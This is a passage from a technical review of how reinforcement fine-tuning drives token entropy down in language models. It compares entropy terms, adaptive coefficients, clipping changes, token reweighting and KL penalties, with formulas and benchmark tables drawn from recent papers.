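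A few tokens have very large effects on entropy. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues multiplied each token's deviation from the mean log-probability by its deviation from the mean advantage. This product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the 0.02% of tokens with the highest values. The top half averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The steady loss of entropy is a small difference between large opposing effects. The top 0.02% alone contributes more than a third as much as the net total.

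Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, found a similar imbalance. They define a token's entropy polarity as its predicted effect on entropy, including the sign of the advantage:

$$P = A\Big(\sum_i p_i S_i - S_k\Big)$$

Its average size was about 0.04, but the median at most positions was around 0.00001, so most tokens barely affected entropy. Zhang and colleagues then trained on only one sign of polarity at a time. Keeping only the updates that lower entropy improved reward early, but entropy fell quickly and exploration suffered later. Keeping only those that raise entropy preserved randomness but weakened learning. In this experiment, many of the updates that taught the task also reduced entropy, so simply removing them to preserve entropy will slow learning.

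### The role of positive advantages

Jin and colleagues tested whether entropy falls mainly because training rewards correct responses or because it penalizes wrong ones. Their baseline, the GRPO run with four updates per batch, ended with an entropy of 0.018 nats and an average accuracy of 45.0%. Training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more ended at 0.015 nats and 42.3% accuracy, while training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less ended at 0.88 nats and 42.7%.

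They explain the result by the fact that the policy samples likely tokens most often, so rewarding samples concentrates the distribution and penalizing them spreads it out. This explanation is incomplete because of the cancellation described above, in which rare tokens appear less often but have larger effects when they do.

For any one prompt, making correct responses more likely is the same as making wrong responses less likely, so with unlimited samples and a single small update, both kinds of training would push the policy in the same average direction. The opposite results must come from something this average leaves out. Possible causes include the small number of samples, the repeated updates, clipping, and the different weights the two versions give to easy and hard prompts. The experiment shows that shifting weight between positive and negative advantages can control entropy, but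 it does not isolate the cause.

A token's effect on entropy depends on its probability as well as the sign of its advantage. When Jin and colleagues ignored a small random share of positive-advantage tokens, final entropy was 0.058 instead of 0.018. It was 0.209 when they ignored the same share of tokens but selected those with high covariance between log-probability and advantage, as the Clip-Cov method does.

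### Repeated updates, training data and clipping

Jin and colleagues also varied the training settings. The table gives entropy at the end of training and average results on the five mathematics benchmarks. The default clipping limits on the probability ratio are 0.80 and 1.20.

| Setting | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch, about 17,000 problems | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
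| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| One update, 616 random problems | 0.029 | 41.2% | 71.8% |
| One update, 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |
| Four updates, upper limit 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Four updates, lower limit 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Four updates, lower limit 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| Four updates, no clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

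After the first update from a batch, the remaining rollouts come from an older version of the policy, so updates on them are called off-policy. Going from one update per batch to four raised the training reward by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but test accuracy rose by less than one percentage point and pass@64 fell. The model was probably overfitting its training problems. Splitting a batch into four also quadruples the number of steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of older data from the effect of more optimization.

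In Jin and colleagues' experiments, smaller training sets generally led to lower entropy, especially at 616 problems. One of the two smallest sets matched the full set's average accuracy, but its pass@64 was almost five points lower. To vary diversity separately from size, they grouped similar problems and compared subsets drawn from a few large groups with random subsets of the same size. The subsets of similar problems gave lower entropy in four of five comparisons, but the differences were mostly small, and diversity had a less clear effect than size.

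The clipping results follow from the four combinations of token probability and advantage. Clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens. The upper limit stops updates that would raise entropy by making these tokens more likely in correct responses, so loosening it preserves entropy. The lower limit stops updates that would reduce entropy by making them less likely in wrong responses, so loosening it reduces entropy. Removing clipping left more entropy than the default limits did, so ordinary clipping contributed to the entropy loss in this setup.

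All these runs used one model, and Jin and colleagues caution that some of the findings may not carry over to others.

### Where the approximation fails

A neural network computes the logits for all tokens and contexts from shared parameters, so an update to one token also affects the model's predictions elsewhere. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) points out that even a small neural network violates the assumption of independent logits. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a simpler formula by assuming that the gradients for different tokens are orthogonal, which is not exactly true even in the three-token example.

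The resulting error may be fairly small. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) estimates that the interactions its own formula omits account for at most 5% of the total change in entropy, though this is for a different measure of entropy, in training with a low learning rate and a KL penalty. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes the exact change as intractable for large models and uses the first-order estimate only as a diagnostic.

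The formula is also inaccurate for large steps. For the distribution of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it predicts that rewarding the middle token with $\eta A = 0.5$ will raise entropy by 0.02 nats, but an exact calculation gives a fall of about 0.02. Wang and colleagues argue that this error is negligible in practice because learning rates are around one millionth. But the learning rate applies to the model's parameters, and changing billions of them together can move a logit by much more than one millionth.

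Entropy can also rise during training. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with four updates per batch, deliberately choosing settings that made the reward suddenly collapse. In all four combinations of model and dataset, entropy rose sharply as the reward fell. Adding up the formula's predicted changes in entropy reproduced the general trend before the collapse, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 against measured entropy. Linear correlations were as low as 0.52, so the formula predicted the direction of the changes better than their size.

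YSS and colleagues then removed the updates with the largest predicted increases in entropy, and all four runs remained stable. When they also removed those with the largest predicted decreases, the runs collapsed earlier than with no filter. Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, for example, collapsed at about step 250 instead of step 500. A developer who tries to prevent entropy collapse by suppressing every update that lowers entropy could therefore cause a different failure.

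### Tokens where the reasoning branches

At most positions in a written solution, such as the closing bracket of an expression, the model has little choice of what to write next. At others, it could plausibly start a new calculation, check the last one or try another method. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* tested how much learning comes from these uncertain positions. It computed the policy gradient from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and found better performance than with all tokens.

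The update rule suggests part of the reason why discarding near-certain tokens removes little of the learning signal. A step changes a sampled token's logit in proportion to $1 - p_k$, so the change is 0.01 times $\eta A$ for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.5 times $\eta A$ for a token at 0.5. Chen and colleagues, in their clipping study, also cite a proof by Han Shen that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. The task reward can therefore change the policy less and less as entropy approaches zero.

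Later comparisons confirm that training on a minority of tokens can produce most of the learning, but the improvement over using all tokens is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% rule with DAPO on six mathematics benchmarks. On average, the 20% rule scored 32.5% against DAPO's 32.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 37.1% against 37.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) reproduced the gain on AIME 2024. On image-reasoning problems, however, training on high-entropy tokens was worse than training on all tokens and only slightly better than training on a random selection.

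The effect on stability varies too. In YSS and colleagues' experiments, the 20% rule kept Qwen3-4B's reward from collapsing completely on one mathematics dataset but only delayed the decline for Gemma3-4B. Wang and colleagues' analysis offers an explanation. At high-entropy positions, rewarding the sampled token tends to lower entropy and penalizing it tends to raise it, so the net effect on entropy depends on the balance of correct and wrong responses.

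High entropy also marks places where the model makes mistakes. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) classed about a quarter of tokens as high-entropy and found that failed rollouts were overrepresented among them. Among low-entropy tokens, successful and failed rollouts looked almost the same. A method that increases randomness at every uncertain position will therefore encourage some useful alternatives along with many errors.

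## Adding an entropy term to the training objective

The most direct remedy for entropy collapse is to reward the policy for staying uncertain. If $J$ is the task objective and $H$ is token entropy, training then maximizes

$$J + \alpha H$$

This is the maximum-entropy objective from earlier reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ is how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. In language models, a small change in $\alpha$ can take the term from having almost no effect to destroying the model's ability to write sentences. Most newer versions of the term are designed to reduce this sensitivity.

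### The optimum for a single choice

Suppose the policy makes one choice and option $i$ earns reward $r_i$. The objective is

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \alpha \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the optimum the derivative with respect to every $p_i$ equals the same constant, $\lambda$:

$$r_i - \alpha(\log p_i + 1) = \lambda$$

This means that $\log p_i$ is $r_i/\alpha$ plus a number shared by all options, which gives

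$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

The result depends heavily on the number of options. If one of four options is correct and earns a reward of 1, a coefficient of 0.1 puts 99.99% of the probability on it. If one token in a vocabulary of 150,000 is correct, the same coefficient gives it only 13%, because the correct token has a weight of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the 149,999 wrong tokens have a weight of 1 each.

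| Coefficient $\alpha$ | Optimal probability of the correct token |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 12.8% |
| 0.084 | 50% |
| 0.07 | 91.4% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% |

A uniform distribution over 150,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.9 nats. The entropy bonus for this distribution is 1.19 at $\alpha = 0.1$, which is more than the reward of 1 for always being correct, and 0.60 at $\alpha = 0.05$.

Unlike in this example, a real response contains thousands of choices, many positions have several acceptable tokens, and the verifier scores the whole response rather than each token. Training also starts from a pretrained model and stops long before it reaches an optimum. The formula still applies at a single position if $r_i$ is the probability that the response ends up correct after token $i$, and if the loss averages the task term and the entropy term over the same tokens. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical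 Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a loss.

With this reading, a preferred token keeps half of its probability only if every alternative would lower the chance of success by about $11.9\,\alpha$, which is 6 percentage points for a coefficient of 0.005 and 1.2 points for 0.001. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces both figures by at least half. Many tokens in a long solution matter less than that, because the model can recover from one odd word. The task reward therefore gives ordinary wording little protection, even with coefficients far below those in the table. The main protection is that the pretrained model starts with almost no probability on unsuitable tokens.

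### Why a fixed coefficient is hard to set

Verma describes the problem in successive versions of a 4-billion-parameter search agent. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps and learning stalled. The next two versions added an entropy term at every token. Entropy still collapsed with a small coefficient, and the model produced incoherent text with a large one. Verma concludes that no constant coefficient can work, because the pressure toward low entropy changes during training. Two versions of one agent are weak evidence for such a general claim, and a constant coefficient has worked for the length of some other runs, but the explanation fits the wider pattern.

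Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, argue that a large vocabulary makes the problem worse. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability, $-(1 + \log p)$, is about 20 when the probability is one in a billion and about −0.9 when it is 0.9. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found that on average fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens had a probability above one in a million. Nearly the whole vocabulary is therefore in the range where the derivative is largest, and the entropy term applies at every token of a long response. In their run with an entropy coefficient of 0.05, the policy moved toward a uniform distribution.

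This argument shows where the term pushes probability, but it overstates how fast. Training adjusts logits rather than probabilities directly, and the single-logit formula, $-p(H + \log p)$, gives only about 0.00000002 for a token with a probability of one in a billion. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes pressure on probabilities, not the actual update. Because the push strengthens as unlikely tokens gain probability, entropy could stay stable for a long time and then rise abruptly.

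In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, and entropy exploded by step 40. The distribution for the first token of an answer had become almost uniform, with many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. Entropy was high at nearly every position, whereas in the original model it was high at only a few. Jiang and colleagues suggest that one strange token makes the following text harder to predict, which leads to more strange tokens.

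The usable range differs between studies:

| Study | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 0.001 | Reduced the collapse |
| Jin and colleagues | 0.002 | Entropy kept rising late in training |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.001 | Little control over entropy |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.005 | Explosion by step 40 |
| He and colleagues | 0.001 | Entropy fell further and test accuracy was lower |
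| He and colleagues | 0.005 | Entropy held up better and test accuracy was higher |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.05 | Nearly uniform distribution |

Copying an entropy coefficient from a published recipe is unreliable, even for the same model. Jiang and colleagues trained the same base model as Jin and colleagues, but on different problems and with different clipping limits. In one setup, a coefficient of 0.001 was enough and 0.002 was too much, while in the other, 0.001 barely had an effect. A coefficient of 0.005 ruined Jiang and colleagues' run but was the better choice in He and colleagues' comparison.

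A fixed entropy term also changes the objective the policy is trained on, even if entropy never explodes. *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention* (2025) avoids this by leaving entropy out of the loss. Its method perturbs the input to make the model more uncertain while it samples responses, then updates the policy with the original task reward.

### Adapting the coefficient to a target

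He and colleagues, who developed the Skywork reasoning models, made the coefficient depend on the measured entropy. At training step $k$, let $e_k$ be the current entropy and $h$ the target. The coefficient is

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } e_k \le h \\ 0 & \text{if } e_k > h \end{cases}$$

and the stored value $c_k$ changes after each step:

$$c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } e_k < h \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } e_k > h \end{cases}$$

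They set the target to 0.2 nats, $\Delta$ to 0.005 and the starting value $c_0$ to zero. If entropy is below the target for the first four steps, the coefficient is 0, then 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015. The coefficient can briefly reach values that would ruin a run if they stayed in place, because the term switches off once entropy passes the target.

As written, the update rule also pushes $c_k$ below zero while entropy is above the target. After 20 such steps, $c_k$ would be −0.1, and the entropy term would reward lower entropy once entropy fell below the target. He et al. define the coefficient in their loss as non-negative, so an implementation should keep $c_k$ from going below zero.

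During training of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, entropy mostly stayed above 0.2 and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily. In separate experiments with several updates per batch, He and colleagues found that adaptive control improved test accuracy, but entropy still fell faster than with one update per batch. Making fewer updates per batch can therefore be a better first step than adding an entropy term.

The results depend on the target. Jin and colleagues used the same rule in the run that held entropy near its starting value of 0.37 nats, and also tried Skywork's target of 0.2. All three runs in the table made four updates per batch and trained only on mathematics.

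| Run | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, pass@64 | LiveCodeBench, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy term | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Target of 0.2 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
| Target of 0.37 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |

The lower target reduced average accuracy in mathematics. Both runs with the entropy term lost around half of their programming accuracy, which the mathematics reward did not measure. Jin and colleagues sampled these answers at a temperature of 1, which hurts the accuracy of a more random policy, so some of the loss might disappear at a lower temperature.

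Hu and colleagues also retrained three models with the Skywork method. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.9 points higher than with GRPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1.0 point higher for a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and 0.8 points lower for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. An adaptive coefficient is safer than a constant one, but it does not reliably improve accuracy.

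The prompts in a batch also affect the strength of the entropy term. When all responses to a prompt get the same reward, they give no task signal, but their tokens still contribute to the entropy term. If half the tokens in a batch come from such groups of responses, the entropy term acts on twice as many tokens as the task term. For prompts the model always answers correctly, training only makes it less certain. He et al. remove groups with uniform rewards because they increase the relative weight of the entropy term and can destabilize training.

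### Rewarding entropy at chosen positions

An adaptive coefficient controls how much entropy to add, but not which tokens or positions the entropy term covers. Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, restricts the term to plausible tokens and to positions where the next token is uncertain.

At each position, SIREN keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen $p$. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes entropy within that set. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and $p = 0.9$, SIREN keeps the first two, whose rescaled probabilities are 0.78 and 0.22 and whose entropy is 0.53 nats. Moving probability to the third token no longer directly increases the entropy. SIREN then averages this entropy over only the most uncertain positions in each response.

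Instead of rewarding ever higher entropy, SIREN penalizes the squared distance from a reference value:

$$J - \beta(\bar H - H_0)^2$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average entropy over the selected tokens and positions, $H_0$ is its value at the first training step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls entropy down when it is too high and up when it is too low.

Jiang and colleagues compared SIREN with a fixed entropy term and with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. They measured average accuracy and majority-vote accuracy, which scores the most common of several sampled answers. The last three rows show results for SIREN with parts removed.

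| Method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority-vote accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed coefficient of 0.001 | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| SIREN | 54.6% | 46.1% |
| SIREN without the token restriction | 49.2% | 43.1% |
| SIREN without the position restriction | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| SIREN without the reference value | 44.3% | 30.6% |

The reference value mattered most. Without it, entropy rose too high even with a coefficient of 0.0001 and with the term still limited to plausible tokens and uncertain positions. Entropy therefore still needs a limit even when the positions are chosen carefully.

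SIREN's 5.4-point gain over the fixed coefficient in majority voting is less certain than it looks, because more than half of it comes from five more correct answers, three on AIME 2024 and two on AIME 2025. Each test has only 30 questions but counts as much as a larger benchmark. The gain in average accuracy was smaller, at 1.6 points.

A later method, position-aware entropy calibration, uses gradual weights instead of a strict cutoff. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, score each position as

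$$s = \frac{H'}{\log n} + \beta\,\frac{2p_2}{p_1 + p_2}$$

where $H'$ is the entropy within the set of $n$ plausible tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities, and $\beta$ is 0.3. The second fraction is 1 when the top two tokens are tied and approaches zero when one dominates. Positions scoring above the response's 80th percentile get the most weight. No gradient passes through the weights, so training cannot raise the term by manipulating which positions count.

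PAEC rewards the weighted entropy and adds a penalty when it falls below a fixed fraction of its early-training value. The penalty is zero above that floor. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it gave these averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Majority-vote accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Entropy term at every position | 37.0% | 31.1% |
| Coefficient adapted to difficulty and training state | 38.7% | 32.4% |
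| PAEC | 41.6% | 32.7% |

Lowering the cutoff from the 80th percentile to the 30th reduced majority-vote accuracy to 36.6%, about the same as with an entropy term at every position. This supports applying the term at fewer positions. But PAEC's average accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than the adaptive coefficient's, so most of its advantage was in majority-vote accuracy.

In an example response, PAEC gave high weights to words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let", which often begin a new step. Yang and colleagues note that the score does not measure whether a different token would change the rest of the solution. A selective entropy term can still reward uncertainty between two wordings of the same step.

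Hu and colleagues take a different approach with a method called Info-GRPO, which seeks variety between responses rather than within them. Half of the 16 rollouts for each prompt use the ordinary prompt, and the other half add a line naming a random seed from 1 to 10. The added term is

$$0.005\,\big(0.5\,H_{\text{plain}} - H_{\text{seeded}}\big)$$

The entropy term mildly rewards entropy on ordinary prompts and penalizes it more strongly on seeded ones. Different seeds can then lead to different solutions while the model is confident in each. Across four models, average accuracy was 0.2 to 4.0 points higher than with GRPO. The seeds are only for training, so users see the model's behavior on ordinary prompts, where the term rewards some randomness.

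### Adding entropy to the advantage

Some methods use entropy to decide how strongly to reinforce a token, without rewarding entropy itself. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, the advantage of token $t$ becomes

$$A_t' = A_t + \min\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$ for GRPO and $\kappa = 2$. The addition can be at most half the size of the original advantage, so it never changes the sign. Training treats $H_t$ as a constant, which means that no gradient directly raises entropy.

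In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two correct, the advantages are +1.73 for correct rollouts and −0.58 for wrong ones. At a position with 0.8 nats of entropy, these become +2.05 and −0.29. At a position with 0.05 nats, they change only slightly, to +1.75 and −0.56. The method therefore reinforces uncertain choices more strongly in correct responses and penalizes them less in wrong ones.

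Reinforcing an uncertain choice usually makes it more certain. After 2,000 steps, entropy was 0.17 nats with the method that reinforces uncertain choices and 0.34 with the GRPO baseline, which already used a higher upper clipping limit. An ordinary entropy term kept entropy higher, but entropy spiked after step 1,500. Calling both methods entropy bonuses is misleading because the first lowers entropy and the second raises it.

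Cheng and colleagues report higher single-attempt accuracy for both base models they trained with GRPO. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 on AIME 2024 rose from 46.7% to 56.7%. For the mathematics model, it fell from 83.3% to 80.0% on AIME 2024 but rose from 57.4% to 63.6% on AIME 2025. In a direct comparison on the general-purpose model, the modified advantage gave higher single-attempt accuracy than the entropy term on three of four benchmarks. The exception was AIME 2024, where accuracy was 12.6% with the modified advantage and 16.0% with the entropy term.

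Other researchers found less evidence that the method widens exploration. Jin and colleagues' run with it ended with an entropy of 0.017 nats, slightly below their GRPO run. It had the highest average math accuracy in their comparison, 45.5%, but its pass@64 was 71.0%, compared with 71.3% for GRPO. Jiang and colleagues found that the method had lower average accuracy than Dr. GRPO, 43.5% compared with 44.2%.

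The method also led Cheng and colleagues' model to write longer responses, with more connecting words and more sentences about checking its work, while repetition stayed about the same. In one example, the baseline gave a wrong answer in 725 tokens and their model gave a correct one in 3,023. The added quantity is never negative, so it favors tokens at uncertain positions whether or not the response is correct. More visible checking therefore doesn't by itself show that the model reasons better. Comparing the models at equal response length would help determine whether it does.

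### Choosing a term and recognizing failure

Adding an entropy term is reasonable when falling token entropy has begun to lower the model's pass@k at large $k$ and making fewer updates per batch has not helped. There is little reason to add one only to improve single-attempt accuracy, since most of the measured gains are small. The term also makes the model less confident in its outputs, and in tasks with many turns, one random action can spoil the rest of the episode.

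A sensible starting point is a coefficient that drops to zero when entropy is above a target based on the model's entropy before training. The developer should run the same recipe without the term for comparison and remove groups whose rewards are all equal. If the model starts producing strange tokens even though average entropy is close to the target, restricting the term to plausible tokens addresses the problem more directly than lowering the coefficient.

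If the entropy term is too weak, the entropy curve stays close to that of the comparison run, and rewards within each group become more alike. Verma warns that such a run can look healthy because the loss keeps changing and nothing crashes. Another warning sign is an adaptive coefficient that keeps growing while entropy stays below the target.

If the term is too strong, entropy rises without levelling off. The median token entropy is especially useful for detecting this, because useful exploration should mostly affect positions where the model was already uncertain, whereas runaway entropy makes even routine tokens unpredictable. The developer should also track how much probability falls outside the set of plausible tokens and read a few sampled responses. Incoherent text, more responses that reach the length limit and fewer that contain a final answer are reasons to stop the run and return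 to an earlier checkpoint.

These checks need to continue for the whole run, because a coefficient that works in a short trial can still fail later. Jiang and colleagues' model failed within 40 steps, but the spike in Cheng and colleagues' run came only after 1,500.

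## Controlling entropy through the update rule

An entropy term changes the quantity that training maximizes. A developer can instead leave the reward alone and change which updates training applies, or how strongly it applies them. As the covariance result implies, entropy rises if training reinforces more of the unlikely tokens in correct responses or penalizes fewer of them in wrong ones. These methods don't need a coefficient to weigh entropy against reward, but they still affect behavior that the verifier doesn't measure.

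### Raising the upper clipping limit

The simplest change is to raise the upper clipping limit and leave the lower one unchanged. *DAPO* raises the upper limit from 1.20 to 1.28, so the ceiling for a token at probability 0.01 rises from 0.012 to 0.0128, while a token at 0.9 is unaffected. The difference compounds over training. If the limits held exactly, a token would need at least 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and at least 16 under the new one.

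The tokens that hit the upper limit in ByteDance's runs had an average probability below 0.2, which supports the idea that the limit mostly restricts unlikely tokens. Raising the limit increased entropy, and accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 36% to 38%. The complete DAPO recipe took the same model from 30% to 50%, so most of the gain came from its other changes.

The effect of the higher limit varied in other studies. Cui and colleagues found that it improved average accuracy from 45.8% to 47.2% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 38.6% to 38.8% for the 7B model, but training gradually became unstable. In Chen and colleagues' clipping study, the higher limit raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 24.4% to 30.5%, while an entropy term lowered accuracy to 21.6%.

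Chen and colleagues also tried limits that depend on the token's probability and change during training. In the schedule that worked best for this model, unlikely tokens in correct responses start with extra room to rise, which shrinks over the first half of training. In the second half, unlikely tokens in wrong responses get more room to fall. Entropy therefore rises and then declines. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 33.1%. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, it was 17.0%, compared with 15.9% for GRPO.

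### Keeping the gradient of clipped tokens

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found that raising the upper limit on probability ratios was less effective when it made 16 updates from each batch. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often marked a turn in the reasoning but had low probabilities in the base model. After the first update, their ratios tended to exceed the limit, so they contributed nothing to later updates from that batch.

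MiniMax's alternative, clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO), limits the weight of an update without cancelling it. For each token, training maximizes

$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A_i\,\log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

where sg means that training treats the weight as a constant. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every token still gets a gradient in proportion to its advantage, and the limit only bounds how much the ratio can amplify it.

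*CE-GPPO* (2025), from Kuaishou, also keeps these gradients but scales them with a separate coefficient on each side of the clipping range. The table shows the factor that multiplies the advantage when a token is outside this range.

| Method | Correct response, ratio above the upper limit | Wrong response, ratio below the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| CISPO | $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | The ratio itself |
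| CE-GPPO | $\beta_2(1+\varepsilon)$ | $\beta_1(1-\varepsilon)$ |

The first column mostly contains updates that raise entropy and the second mostly updates that lower it. CISPO restores both, so its net effect on entropy depends on their balance. CE-GPPO can favor the first. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.6. (The paper's prose swaps the two coefficients, so an implementation should follow the formula.)

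In MiniMax's separate training runs of Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. On the same test, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 66.0% after further training with CE-GPPO, 59.7% with the higher clipping limit and 55.3% with GRPO.

### Limiting the few tokens that matter most

Cui and colleagues intervene only on the few tokens with large effects on entropy, which they identify by the product of log-probability and advantage deviations described earlier. Their first method, Clip-Cov, randomly selects tokens whose product is between 1 and 5 and gives them no gradient. It selects 0.02% of all tokens, or about 400 in a batch of two million.

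These thresholds mostly select rare tokens in wrong responses, although common tokens in correct responses can also have large products. If the policy's entropy averages 0.3 nats, its sampled tokens have an average log-probability of about −0.3. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, so even a token with probability 1 has a product of only about 0.8. A token with probability 0.01 and an advantage of −0.58 has a product of 2.5. Clip-Cov therefore preserves entropy largely by not penalizing some rare tokens in wrong responses.

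The second method, KL-Cov, penalizes the policy for changing its predictions on the tokens with the largest products. The penalty measures change from the policy that sampled the batch, rather than from the starting model. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did. For Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were about two percentage points.

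Jin and colleagues didn't find the same improvement in average mathematics accuracy. Clip-Cov matched GRPO's 45.0%, and KL-Cov scored 43.5%. But both methods improved pass@64, Clip-Cov from 71.3% to 75.8% and KL-Cov from 71.3% to 74.4%.

### Reweighting or discarding responses

A developer can also control entropy by changing the relative weights of correct and wrong responses. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* compares several methods that do this. W-Reinforce gives correct responses a smaller fixed weight. EntroPIC multiplies the correct and wrong parts of the objective by $1+\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ and adjusts $\alpha$ to reach a target entropy. For example, if entropy is too low and $\alpha$ is −0.2, correct responses get a weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 1.2. In tests with Qwen3-4B, both methods averaged 46.6% on three mathematics benchmarks,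 slightly below GRPO's 47.2%.

Zhang and colleagues instead reweight each token by its entropy polarity, the predicted effect of its update on entropy. While entropy is falling fast, their method, PAPO, gives updates that lower entropy a weight below 1 and updates that raise it the reciprocal weight. As the fall slows, the weights return toward 1 and can then mildly favor updates that lower entropy. Across six mathematics benchmarks, PAPO averaged 33.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.3% for DAPO, and 39.0% with a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 37.3% for DAPO.

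The most drastic version discards whole responses. The curve-control paper's own method, Entrocraft, compares current entropy with a chosen range. It drops responses with positive advantages when entropy is below the range, and those with negative advantages when entropy is above it. If two of eight responses in a group are correct and entropy is too low, the model would learn only from the six incorrect ones.

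This rule lets a developer schedule entropy over a whole run, much like a learning rate. Training with a fixed target of 0.5 nats became unstable after about 200,000 samples, while training with a target range that fell linearly from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 nats stayed stable through 400,000. According to the paper, wrong responses become scarce as the model improves, so late attempts to raise entropy depend on very few of them. A falling target needs fewer such attempts.

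Entrocraft increased Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 47.2% to about 53% when added to GRPO, and from 47.4% to 49.8% when added to GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses. In the longest runs, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 9.4% with GRPO, 13.6% with the higher clipping limit, 15.0% with Clip-Cov and 16.2% with Entrocraft. The gap between Clip-Cov and Entrocraft is small for a 30-question test, but the other three methods all kept improving on it after GRPO had stopped.

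### The KL penalty as an entropy control

A KL penalty to the starting model also keeps entropy up, because a policy cannot become nearly deterministic without moving away from a reference that spreads its probability. Suppose the reference gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A policy that shifts these to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 has a KL divergence of 0.25 nats from the reference, and the penalty is that divergence times a coefficient.

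But the penalty also discourages changes that don't affect entropy. If the policy reverses the reference's preferences, to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, entropy is still 0.80 nats, but the divergence is 1.17, almost five times larger than for the collapse. The penalty is therefore a poor fit for training that needs to make a rare but correct approach common. When Cui and colleagues tried it, entropy stabilized but accuracy got worse.

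The penalty has benefits outside the trained task. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with and without it and measured accuracy on mathematics problems (MATH) and factual questions (TruthfulQA). They also measured calibration error, the average gap between how often sampled answers agree and how often the most common answer is right.

| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
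|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 49% | 0.10 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 61% | 35% | 0.21 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 51% | 48% | 0.13 |

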